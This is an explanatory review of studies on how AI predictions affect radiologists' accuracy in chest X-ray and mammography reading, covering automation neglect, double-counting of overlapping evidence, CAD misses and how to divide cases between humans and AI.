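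The radiologist moves 30% closer to the AI in both groups. She gains a total of 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 on the first group and loses a total of 40 × 0.045 = 1.8 on the second, so her average distance from the standard stays at 0.17.

Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly wouldn't lose accuracy on average from seeing an extra prediction, even a vague one. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to radiologists' errors in combining the AI's evidence with their own.

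They also sorted cases by the radiologist's own unaided probability, using designs 2 and 3. AI seemed to help radiologists who were unsure and to harm those who were confident that an abnormality was absent. This result deserves more caution, because chance variation between readings could produce a similar pattern. If a radiologist reports 50% for a healthy patient, partly by chance, her next reading will probably be lower and therefore better, with or without AI. If she reports 2% instead, her next reading has little room to improve and plenty of room to get worse. The AI's probability doesn't vary between readings, so sorting by it avoids this problem.

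### Would a different standard change the result?

If the AI sometimes detected abnormalities that the five specialists missed, radiologists who followed it would look less accurate than they were.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other standards. Two of these used answers from the experiment's radiologists instead of the specialists, including only answers given without AI and leaving out the radiologist being scored. Negative numbers in the table mean that radiologists were closer to the standard than with the X-ray alone. Standard errors are in brackets.

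| Diagnostic standard | Effect of AI | Effect of history |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists who saw the history (main analysis) | +0.003 (0.004) | −0.009 (0.004) |
| Same, with 30% instead of 50% as the cut-off for "present" | −0.001 (0.004) | −0.011 (0.004) |
| Same, limited to cases with a clear answer | +0.007 (0.004) | −0.004 (0.004) |
| The specialists' average probability, with no cut-off | −0.006 (0.003) | −0.007 (0.003) |
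| Other participants who saw the history | +0.008 (0.004) | −0.014 (0.004) |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +0.019 (0.004) | +0.003 (0.004) |

AI brought no large benefit by any of these standards. The estimates range from an improvement of 0.006, about 3% of the unaided distance, to a loss of 0.019. The latter probably exaggerates the harm, because it comes from comparing radiologists with colleagues who had no AI. Radiologists who move towards the AI's prediction tend to move away from those colleagues, whoever is right.

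The claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists is less secure. When the other participants' assessments were used as the standard instead of the specialists', the AI's AUC was higher than that of only 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the patient history. The AI's assessments may have been closer to those of the Mount Sinai specialists than to those of the participants, which would be consistent with the AI being better than most participants. But these checks can't confirm that it was better, because they all rely on people's opinions of the same images.

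### How much is the history worth?

The 4% improvement may overstate the gain in accuracy, because the specialists who set the standard had also read the history. If a doctor's note mentions suspected pneumonia, for example, both the specialists and the radiologists who read it may raise their estimates, even if the patient does not have pneumonia. Their estimates will then agree more closely, which the experiment measures as greater accuracy.

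The last two rows of the table show that the effect of patient history depended on whom the radiologists were compared with. Seeing the history brought them 0.014 closer to participants who had also seen it, but no closer to participants who had seen only the X-ray. In each case, radiologists agreed best with participants who had the same information.

Patient history may still be useful. If the notes contain real evidence, people who set the standard from the X-ray alone will miss some diagnoses, and a radiologist who uses the notes well will be marked down for disagreeing with those people. That biases the standard against history, while a standard set by people who read the history may be biased in its favour. Avoiding both biases would require a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the notes, such as a CT scan for every patient, which routine care doesn't provide.

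The improvement was also smaller, and no longer statistically significant, both when the researchers kept only cases with a clear answer and when they corrected for radiologists' habits of reporting probabilities that were too high or too low. The 4% figure is better read as greater agreement with informed colleagues than as a measured gain in correct diagnoses, although a patient's symptoms plausibly help with diagnosis.

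The choice of standard also put the AI at a disadvantage, since the specialists' answers drew on information that it never received.

### Order effects and effort

The order of the readings may also have hidden a benefit. When Agarwal and colleagues used only the first condition each radiologist met in designs 1 and 2, the AI increased the distance from the standard by an estimated 0.011 (standard error 0.018). This agrees with the main result but is weak evidence for it, because the margin of error also allows an improvement of about 0.02. More reassuringly, the effect of AI on accuracy didn't differ significantly between designs or between sessions. Even in design 3, where radiologists saw the AI's predictions on a second look at every X-ray, the estimated effect was almost the same as in design 1.

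Radiologists might also have paid less attention than they would with real patients. To test this, the researchers randomly chose some participants in designs 1 and 3 and offered them a chance to win a $120 gift card, which increased the closer their answers were to the specialists'. The bonus changed the effect of AI on accuracy by only −0.002 (standard error 0.012). Participants offered the bonus moved further towards the AI's predictions than the others did (0.054 against 0.033), but a joint test of all the differences between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.17).

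The researchers also compared the participants with the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients. An algorithm converted the original written reports into yes-or-no answers. For the two main findings, both groups disagreed with the specialists in about 19% of cases, so the participants performed about as well as doctors diagnosing real patients. The comparison used only unaided readings, so it is only weak evidence of how the original doctors would have responded to AI. A radiologist who could be sued for missing a tumour might follow an AI's warning more readily than one reading old cases for a study.

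### Which radiologists gained from AI?

In this experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI on the two main findings. If a hospital could identify these radiologists in advance, it could give the tool only to them.

In 2024, Yu and colleagues tried to predict which radiologists would gain from AI, using 140 of the radiologists from designs 1 and 2 and 15 findings for which CheXpert gave predictions. They measured each radiologist's error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, the change ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools didn't predict who would gain.

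Radiologists' unaided accuracy also did not predict how much AI helped them. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between the two when they used the same readings to measure skill and improvement (p < 0.001), but it was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. Using the same readings is misleading because a radiologist with an unlucky set of unaided readings looks both unskilled and greatly helped by AI. Earlier claims that AI mainly helps weaker readers may need checking for the same mistake.

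The effect of seeing the AI's prediction depended on its accuracy. When the prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing it brought radiologists 0.7 points closer to that average. When it was off by 20 to 40 points, seeing it moved them 1.5 points further away, and the loss grew with the size of the error, reaching 16.8 points when the AI was off by more than 80. The gain and the losses resemble an AI-right effect and an AI-wrong effect. The gain was small but applied to 176,130 assessments, while only 371 were in the group with the largest loss. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size, which is consistent with the harm from middling predictions about patients without the abnormality. The errors were real ones made by CheXpert, so harder images may account for part of the difference.

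In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) re-examined the question with all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration. A radiologist is well calibrated here if her average confidence matches how often she is right. If she is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time, the gap is 5 points. To avoid the mistake Yu and colleagues identified, Martin measured both traits on patients other than the one used to measure improvement.

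Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 percentage points less from AI (p = 0.005). Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more (p = 0.026). Neither trait was a significant predictor alone (p = 0.96 for calibration), probably because more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so the two relationships partly offset each other. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin for the finding that better-calibrated radiologists gain more, but this is true only when comparing radiologists with similar accuracy.

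The finding is best treated as a lead for further research. Martin didn't preregister the analysis, and the calibration result wasn't significant in design 1 or design 2 alone, or with a different measure of calibration. The experiment also didn't change anyone's calibration, so it can't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

Martin reports that average accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it, but gives no margin of error for the rise. This is compatible with the main result because accuracy here records only whether a radiologist's probability fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists', across 15 findings, most of them rare. A move from 10% to 30% on a healthy patient doesn't change this measure, though it increases the distance from the specialists' probability. On 13 of the same findings, Agarwal and colleagues found no change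 in average distance (+0.001, with a standard error of 0.001).

### Why might another system help?

Other chest X-ray systems have produced better results. In a 2021 multi-reader multi-case study, *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray interpretation by radiologists*, Seah, Tang and colleagues found that a commercial system made radiologists more accurate.

The difference in design is unlikely to explain the difference in results. Designs 2 and 3 also compared the same radiologists on the same patients with and without AI, and they showed no more benefit than design 1, which didn't make that comparison. A difference between the AI systems is a more likely explanation. As the break-even calculation showed, radiologists could treat two systems the same way and gain only from the one that makes fewer errors. The choice of cases, the diagnostic standard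 and how the output appears on screen could matter too.

The two experiments therefore don't necessarily conflict. Agarwal and colleagues tested one academic model from 2019, which gave radiologists a list of probabilities without marking anything on the image. Their result shows that an AI can be more accurate than most of its users without making them more accurate, but not that every system will have this result. To find out how much the result depends on the system, researchers would need to give the same radiologists both systems on the same cases.

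## Why did accurate predictions not make the radiologists more accurate?

Extra evidence shouldn't make someone who weighs it correctly less accurate on average, because she can ignore what doesn't help. Yet the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were no more accurate on average when they saw predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own (automation neglect), and they treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same image (signal dependence neglect). The second mistake is the more important part of the explanation, because automation neglect alone can make good advice less useful but can't make it harmful.

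### A model of updating

The model uses odds instead of probabilities. A 20% probability of pneumonia means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears in patients with the disease divided by how often it appears in patients without it. If an AI gives a particular prediction to 40% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, that prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who updates correctly on independent evidence multiplies her odds by this ratio, so odds of 0.25 become 1, a probability of 50%.

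Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each source of evidence can then have its own weight:

log(aided odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(unaided odds)

The economist David Grether proposed this form in 1980 to describe errors in how people judge probabilities. Someone who updates correctly has b = d = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what she already knows. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, and automation bias means that b is larger than d. The term "automation bias" usually has a broader meaning, but here it refers only to these weights.

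### Why too little weight does no harm by itself

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4 for her. She should raise her estimate to 50%, but with b = 0.26 and d = 1, she raises it only to 26%.

Suppose also that she recommends follow-up whenever the probability is above one third, which makes sense if missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm. At 26% she doesn't recommend it, although at 50% she should. She would have made the same decision without the AI, so it didn't help her.

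In other cases, even the weakened evidence moves her past the cut-off. The full evidence would have done so too, so she changes only decisions that she should have changed. Automation neglect therefore can't explain why AI predictions between about 20% and 60% made radiologists less accurate.

Giving the AI too much weight can do harm. If the AI's likelihood ratio is 1.5, the radiologist should raise her estimate from 20% to 27% and keep the same decision. If she gives the AI double the correct weight (b = 2), she raises it to 36% and recommends an unnecessary follow-up.

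This argument holds only if d equals 1. If d is below 1, radiologists discount their own evidence whenever they see an AI prediction, even one that contains no information. With d = 0.88, seeing such a prediction would move a radiologist's estimate from 32% to 34%, across the cut-off.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's prediction and the radiologist's judgment are based on the same X-ray, so they often depend on the same features. In the experiment, radiologists reported higher probabilities when the AI's prediction was higher, even among patients with the same diagnostic standard.

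An invented example shows why overlap matters. Of 1,000 patients, 150 have pneumonia. The X-rays of 100 patients show a faint patch. Without AI, the radiologist gives each of these 100 patients a 20% chance of pneumonia. She is right about them as a group, because 20 of them have it. The AI gives some of the 1,000 patients a 41% chance.

| Patients | With pneumonia: share given 41% | Without pneumonia: share given 41% | Likelihood ratio |
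|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 85 of 850 (10%) | 4 |
| The 100 with a faint patch | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0.8 |

Across all patients, a prediction of 41% is a warning, because most healthy patients have clear lungs and get a much lower number. But the AI gives 41% to half of the healthy patients with a faint patch. The radiologist has already taken the patch into account, so she learns little from the prediction. It is even slightly reassuring, because patients whose patch is caused by pneumonia get this prediction less often than those whose patch is harmless. Of the 48 patients with a faint patch and a prediction of 41%, 8 have pneumonia, so the correct probability is about 17%.

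A radiologist who ignores the overlap uses the ratio of 4 instead of 0.8. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, her log-odds become

0.26 × log 4 + 0.88 × log 0.25 = 0.36 − 1.22 = −0.86,

which is a probability of about 30%. She should have moved down from 20% to 17% but moved up instead. Over the 48 patients, her average distance from the correct diagnosis grows from 0.30 to about 0.37. With correct updating it would have fallen to 0.28.

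This radiologist underweights the AI's evidence but is still misled by it, so someone who saw only this case might conclude that she trusts AI too much. The weight b affects how far she moves, while the overlap determines which way she ought to move. Her underweighting limits her error, because if a training course persuaded her to give the AI's evidence full weight but taught her nothing about overlap, she would go to 50%, even further from the right answer.

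Radiologists can therefore underweight AI predictions on average and still make large errors in particular cases, including those where researchers plant wrong suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues did in mammography.

### How the unaided readings reveal the weights

Researchers cannot control what a radiologist notices in an X-ray, whereas in laboratory experiments on probability they can decide exactly what evidence people get, for example by drawing coloured balls from an urn. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used each radiologist's unaided probability as a measure of her own evidence and compared it with her aided probability for the same patient. Only designs 2 and 3 provide both probabilities, so the estimates come from 11,420 pairs of answers by 68 of the 227 participants.

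The last quantity the researchers needed was the AI's likelihood ratio. They calculated the version that ignores overlap from only the AI's prediction and how common the abnormality was. For the version that allows for overlap, they had to estimate how often the abnormality was present given both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided answers. They did this with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, and made each estimate with a model trained on other patients.

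A radiologist's answers also vary by chance from one reading to the next, which would distort the estimated weights. To reduce this distortion, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray as an instrument, a second measurement that reflects the information in the image but not the first reader's random errors.

They then compared three versions of the model. The J-statistic in the table measures how badly each version fits, so lower is better. Standard errors are in brackets.

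| How the radiologist treats the AI's evidence | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of her own | 0.26 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.01) | 3.25 |
| Allows for overlap on the abnormality in question | 0.25 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.01) | 32.22 |
| Also takes the patient's other abnormalities into account | 0.53 (0.05) | 1.02 (0.01) | 29.27 |

The version that ignores overlap fits significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). All three show automation neglect.

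The calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that among patients with the same diagnostic standard and the same unaided probabilities, the AI's prediction is unrelated to anything else the radiologist noticed. This assumption could easily fail. A radiologist might put two patients at 20%, one because of a faint patch and the other because of a worrying fever despite clear lungs. The AI responds to the patch but has no information about the fever, so the radiologist should interpret a prediction of 41% differently for each patient. The researchers reduced this problem by including the radiologist's probabilities for the patient's other abnormalities, but those can't capture everything she noticed. If the assumption fails, the error would mainly affect the versions that allow for overlap, and therefore the comparison between versions.

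Agarwal and colleagues also did not preregister the model tests, so they had more freedom in choosing this analysis than they had for the average effects. The same version also fits best when they include all the abnormalities for which the AI gave predictions, with b again at 0.26, which is some reassurance. But d is then 1.07 instead of 0.88, so it is less certain that radiologists discount their own evidence than that they respond weakly to the AI.

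### How well does the model match the results?

The strongest evidence for signal dependence neglect is that radiologists' probabilities rose when they saw AI predictions between 20% and 60%. The researchers estimate that a radiologist who updated correctly would have lowered her probability. Of the three cases they fitted (correct updating, automation neglect alone, and automation neglect with signal dependence neglect), only the last reproduces the rise.

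This comparison is more informative than the loss of accuracy in the same range. Suppose a radiologist correctly raises her estimate of the probability of an abnormality from 10% to 40%, because 40% of such patients have one. Her average distance from the standard still grows from 0.42 to 0.48. Greater distance within one range of predictions therefore doesn't prove that radiologists updated badly, and movement in the wrong direction is better evidence that they did.

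The researchers also sorted the readings by comparing the likelihood ratio that ignores overlap with the one that allows for it. Negative numbers mean that seeing the AI's prediction brought radiologists closer to the standard.

| What happens if a radiologist ignores overlap | Share of readings | Observed effect of AI | Effect predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves the right way, but no further than she should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 |
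| She moves the right way, but may go too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 |
| She moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 |

The model predicts the correct direction of the effect in every row, including the harm in the last row, which neither correct updating nor automation neglect alone would produce. But the effects it predicts are much too small. In the middle row, which covers more than half of the readings, it predicts almost no harm.

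Some of the gap may come from how the cases were sorted. The second likelihood ratio depends on the radiologist's unaided answer, so chance variation between readings can look like an effect of the AI, just as it can when cases are sorted by that answer directly. This could exaggerate both the gain in the top row and the losses in other rows. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

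### Other explanations

Fear of being sued could make radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower one. In the simplest version, they would always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. That rule can't explain why radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI gave a very low prediction, and it fits the data worse than the selected model. A milder habit, such as being more reluctant to lower a probability than to raise it, is harder to rule out. The participants faced no legal risk in the study, but they may have brought the habit from work.

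Miscalibration is a more serious challenge. The radiologists reported an average probability of 23% for the two main findings, but the specialists counted those findings as present in only about 15% of assessments. Suppose a radiologist reports 20% for patients of whom only 12% have the abnormality. Correcting her answer would mean cutting her odds by almost half, even if the AI added no information. The researchers' method would count that correction as part of the AI's proper likelihood ratio, so her overestimate could be mistaken for signal dependence neglect.

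To check this, Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the unaided probabilities to match how often the abnormalities were present. The version that ignores overlap still fitted best, but b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. They describe their results as robust to this adjustment. That seems fair for signal dependence neglect, but the case for automation neglect becomes much weaker, because radiologists then appear to give the two sources nearly equal weight and to respond too little to both.

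Radiologists may also have reasoned correctly from wrong beliefs about the AI. Radiologists who think the AI is less accurate than it is will give it too little weight, and those who think it detects things they can't see will treat its evidence as independent of their own. Agarwal and colleagues don't try to distinguish wrong beliefs from faulty reasoning. The difference matters for training, since better information about the system might correct wrong beliefs. The participants' short introduction to the AI probably didn't teach them how much its errors overlap with their own. To learn that, they would need to compare their answers, the AI's answers and the correct diagnoses for many patients.

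Another possibility is that people trust the AI about as much as they should but trust themselves too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found this in an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated 2026). Participants judged whether statements were true or false with help from GPT-4o, a leading language model in mid-2024, whose errors were real rather than planted by the researchers. Participants responded too little to its predictions, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own evidence. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own evidence.

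Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky contrast this with the radiology result, where the low value of b suggests too little confidence in the AI. The two experiments differ in their methods as well as their tasks and participants. The radiology model uses each unaided probability as reported. If a radiologist's unaided answer is already overconfident and she keeps giving it full weight, d will still be 1. The model therefore misses this kind of overconfidence, and the two experiments may disagree less than the estimates suggest.

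### Who should decide which cases?

If radiologists use AI predictions badly, hospitals might do better by dividing the cases between them and the AI. To find the best division, Agarwal and colleagues compared the results of the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with AI for each possible AI prediction, and chose the option with the lowest combined cost of errors and radiologists' time. This calculation uses the experimental results directly, so it doesn't depend on the updating model being right.

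The researchers assumed that AI predictions are free and that a radiologist costs $10 per patient with or without AI. They estimated from the participants' follow-up decisions that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed diagnosis. They didn't know the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, so they tried a wide range of values.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without AI. Few cases should go to radiologists with AI, whatever a missed diagnosis costs. The AI alone does better than a radiologist who sees its prediction when that prediction is a confident one that an abnormality is absent, and radiologists do best without AI when its prediction is uncertain.

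Dividing the cases to minimise errors would also save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having a radiologist read every case alone. If radiologists updated correctly on the AI's predictions, the best arrangement would send many more cases to humans with AI once a missed diagnosis cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a human would reach the same decision.

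Several of the calculation's assumptions are doubtful in a real hospital. It considers one abnormality at a time, but a radiologist has to check the whole X-ray. Even if the AI has already checked for an opacity, she may still need to read the image for everything else, which would remove much of the saving. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but a radiologist who receives only the cases the AI found uncertain might work differently because she would know they are hard. It also measures accuracy against the five specialists' opinion. The AI had a smaller advantage, or none, against other standards, so the share of cases it should decide alone could be lower.

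Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested such policies on people in their fact-checking experiment. They first measured how accurate participants were at each level of AI confidence and used the results to predict the accuracy of five policies. They then tried all five, and the predicted accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy. The best policy used the AI's answer when its confidence was high and gave the other statements to people along with the AI's prediction. Hiding the prediction from them made no detectable difference.

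This agrees with the radiology result that most of the benefit comes from dividing the cases. But when humans had to make every decision, showing them the AI's prediction made them significantly more accurate, which didn't happen with the radiologists. The two results therefore conflict on whether a hospital that can't legally let an AI decide alone would benefit from showing its radiologists the AI's predictions. The division of work may also change as AI improves. The researchers calculated, without running a new experiment, that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI check every statement.

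A reanalysis of design 1 favours giving radiologists the AI's predictions when their time isn't counted, but much less so when even a small penalty is placed on using it. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, trained a model to choose among the same three options, using the X-ray as well as the AI's prediction. The analysis left out all readings with clinical history. The researchers tested the model on 65 X-rays and two findings, or 130 decisions. With no penalty for using radiologists' time, it assigned 69 decisions to the radiologist with AI, 43 to the radiologist alone and 18 to the AI alone. With a penalty of 0.02 on the scale of distance from the standard, the number assigned to the radiologist with AI fell from 69 to 7, and with a penalty of 0.05 it fell to zero.

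Most of those 69 decisions concerned cardiomediastinal abnormality, where the model assigned 47 of 65 X-rays to radiologists with AI. The model's score for that finding was 0.768 (one minus the average distance from the standard), the same as the AI's alone, so involving radiologists brought no measurable gain, with or without AI. Radiologists did help with airspace opacity, raising the score from 0.697 for the AI alone to 0.795. For this finding, the model assigned 39 X-rays to radiologists alone and 22 to radiologists with AI, which is much closer to the division that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. These results come from only 65 X-rays and have no margins of error, so the exact numbers could easily change in another sample.

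## How do wrong AI suggestions affect people reading mammograms?

By the early 2000s, computer-aided detection (CAD) software could mark suspicious spots on a mammogram. It could mislead a reader by marking harmless tissue or by leaving a cancer unmarked. One product, R2 ImageChecker, placed about two marks on each case, so readers had plenty of practice dismissing false ones. An unmarked cancer is harder to guard against because nothing on the screen shows that the software missed it.

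### Cancers without a mark

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial in which the R2 ImageChecker software had made no significant difference to readers' average accuracy. The software had missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers respond to a miss. The researchers therefore put together 60 new cases, half of them cancers. The software's errors on these cases were real, but the researchers chose the cases so that it missed two thirds of the cancers, about twice the proportion it had missed in the trial.

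Twenty readers assessed these cases with CAD and recommended recall (calling the woman back for more tests) for only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the software had misled them or the cancers were hard to see, the researchers asked 19 other readers to assess the same cases without CAD. Those readers recommended recall for 68% of the cancers. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each group.

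| Cases | Without CAD | With CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 90% | 81% | −9 points |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% | −13 points |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 46% | 21% | −25 points |
| Normal, marked (12) | 87% | 92% | +5 points |
| Normal, unmarked (18) | 88% | 94% | +6 points |

Readers with and without CAD both did worse on the cancers that CAD left unmarked. Readers with CAD did 60 percentage points worse on these than on the correctly marked cancers (21% against 81%). For readers without CAD, the gap was 44 points (46% against 90%), so most of the 60-point gap came from the unmarked cancers being harder to see on the images.

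The 25-point difference on unmarked cancers may also overstate the effect of the missing marks. Readers with CAD did 9 points worse even on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped, and slightly better on normal cases. The 9-point difference wasn't statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that readers with CAD were less inclined to recall anyone. CAD may have caused this, or the two groups may have differed to begin with. The researchers couldn't assign readers at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. If a difference between the groups explains the 9 points, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points.

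Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could do harm. Readers may search an unmarked image less carefully, or they may notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the software hasn't marked it. The second habit can be reasonable when most unmarked cases are normal. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, the software had left 6 to 11 normal cases unmarked but only one or two cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. All 20 readers with CAD had taken part in the trial, and nobody warned them that the software would do worse on the new set. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the marks were more useful than before. The experiment therefore measured how readers respond when a familiar tool unexpectedly gets worse, and readers who knew its true error rate might have relied on it less.

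The magazine Patient Care reported a smaller drop in detection in another reader study of CAD. Doctors found 37.4% of the cancers that CAD didn't mark when they read without it, and 30.1% when they read with it. Their detection of the cancers that CAD marked hardly changed (82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it).

### Which readers did CAD help?

CAD had an average effect of about zero in the British trial, but it may have helped some readers and hindered others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial's data to check this in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. Each of the 50 readers had assessed 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with CAD and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. The errors were again ones the software had actually made.

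The researchers ranked the cancers by how many readers missed them without CAD, and the readers by their unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This score is 0 for someone who can't tell cancers from normal cases and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake. For the 44 lower-scoring readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six highest-scoring readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). This is about 32 more cancers recalled in 1,980 readings for the first group and 13 fewer in 90 readings for the second.

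The loss among the best readers is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "best" and "hardest" after looking at where the effects appeared. They also used the same unaided readings to identify the best readers and to measure the effect of CAD, so luck may explain part of the loss. Yu and colleagues identified the same mistake in the chest X-ray data. Without CAD, the six best readers recalled 40% of the hardest cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. If luck explained that whole gap, the six readers' sensitivity would have dropped by about 11 points on a second reading even without CAD.

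Povyakalo and colleagues don't think such luck had much influence, because readers' scores weren't significantly correlated with their sensitivity (p = 0.08), but with 50 readers this is weak evidence. It also isn't clear that wrong output caused the loss, since the effect on the six readers wasn't significant among only the cancers the software had missed. The trial's original researchers had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

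### Wrong BI-RADS suggestions

Later systems went beyond marking spots and suggested how suspicious a mammogram was. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when such a suggestion is wrong. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to give a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. They showed the radiologists a suggested category for each one, which they had chosen themselves but presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

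| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These figures have become a standard illustration of automation bias, but they don't show how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. In their abstract, Dratsch and colleagues describe only aided readings, so there is no unaided accuracy to compare with. They also don't say whether the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were chosen at random. If those 12 were harder to categorise, radiologists would have made more mistakes on them anyway.

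Case difficulty can explain much of such a gap. In the older CAD experiment, readers also had a gap of 60 points between correctly marked and unmarked cancers, but 44 of those points were present without CAD. Case difficulty probably explains less of the gap in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because researchers who plant errors can put them on easy images, but we can't calculate how much less because that experiment had no unaided readings.

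Assigning the wrong suggestions at random would have made the two sets of mammograms equally difficult on average, but the gap in accuracy between them would still have combined the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Suppose inexperienced radiologists working alone would have been correct on 60% of both sets. Then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would instead have been correct on 70% of the 28 mammograms with right suggestions and 35% of the 12 with wrong ones, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 10 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 15. Both scenarios produce the accuracies in the table, about 80% with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones.

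The wrong suggestions still very likely did some harm. If they did none, inexperienced radiologists working alone would have been correct on no more than about 20% of the 12 mammograms, the rate expected from choosing among the five BI-RADS categories at random. That seems implausible, because the most experienced group was correct on almost half of the same mammograms despite the wrong advice.

Later accounts often describe the gap as a fall in accuracy. The Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal, wrote in its press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that inexperienced radiologists' accuracy "fell to less than 20%". Sánchez also writes in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) that accuracy "fell sharply" when AI suggestions were incorrect, but warns that the evidence of harm comes from single or design-limited studies.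 The 79.7% accuracy figure can't be the starting point for a fall because it comes from different mammograms with different advice.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, goes further and describes accuracy as collapsing "despite the underlying images being identical". That would be true if each mammogram had appeared with a right suggestion for some radiologists and a wrong one for others, but Dratsch and colleagues do not describe that design. They more carefully compare one set of cases with another, writing that radiologists were "worse at assigning the correct (BI-RADS) scores" for the cases with wrong suggestions, as quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

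Dratsch and colleagues also calculated a "degree of bias", which reflects how strongly radiologists followed the wrong suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, the average was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The direction of the errors matters because a hard image could lead radiologists to rate it too high or too low, whereas wrong advice should pull them towards the category it suggests. The images alone also can't explain the difference between the groups, because everyone read the same ones. But inexperienced radiologists might have rated these images too high without any advice, so the measure supports the case for automation bias but doesn't show how far the advice shifted their ratings.

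### The missing comparison

The aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues included readings without AI, which Dratsch and colleagues don't report. The AI's false marks had no visible net effect on the most experienced radiologists. Without the unaided readings for comparison, these radiologists' doubts about the marked arteries could have been mistaken for automation bias. The least experienced radiologists became more suspicious with the AI's false marks, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21.

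In the same comparison, the least experienced radiologists found every aneurysm with AI, up from 69% without it. Their specificity was lower with AI (66% against 81%), but that difference wasn't significant. A study that looked only at false marks would have missed the gain in sensitivity, which could matter more to patients than the extra scans.

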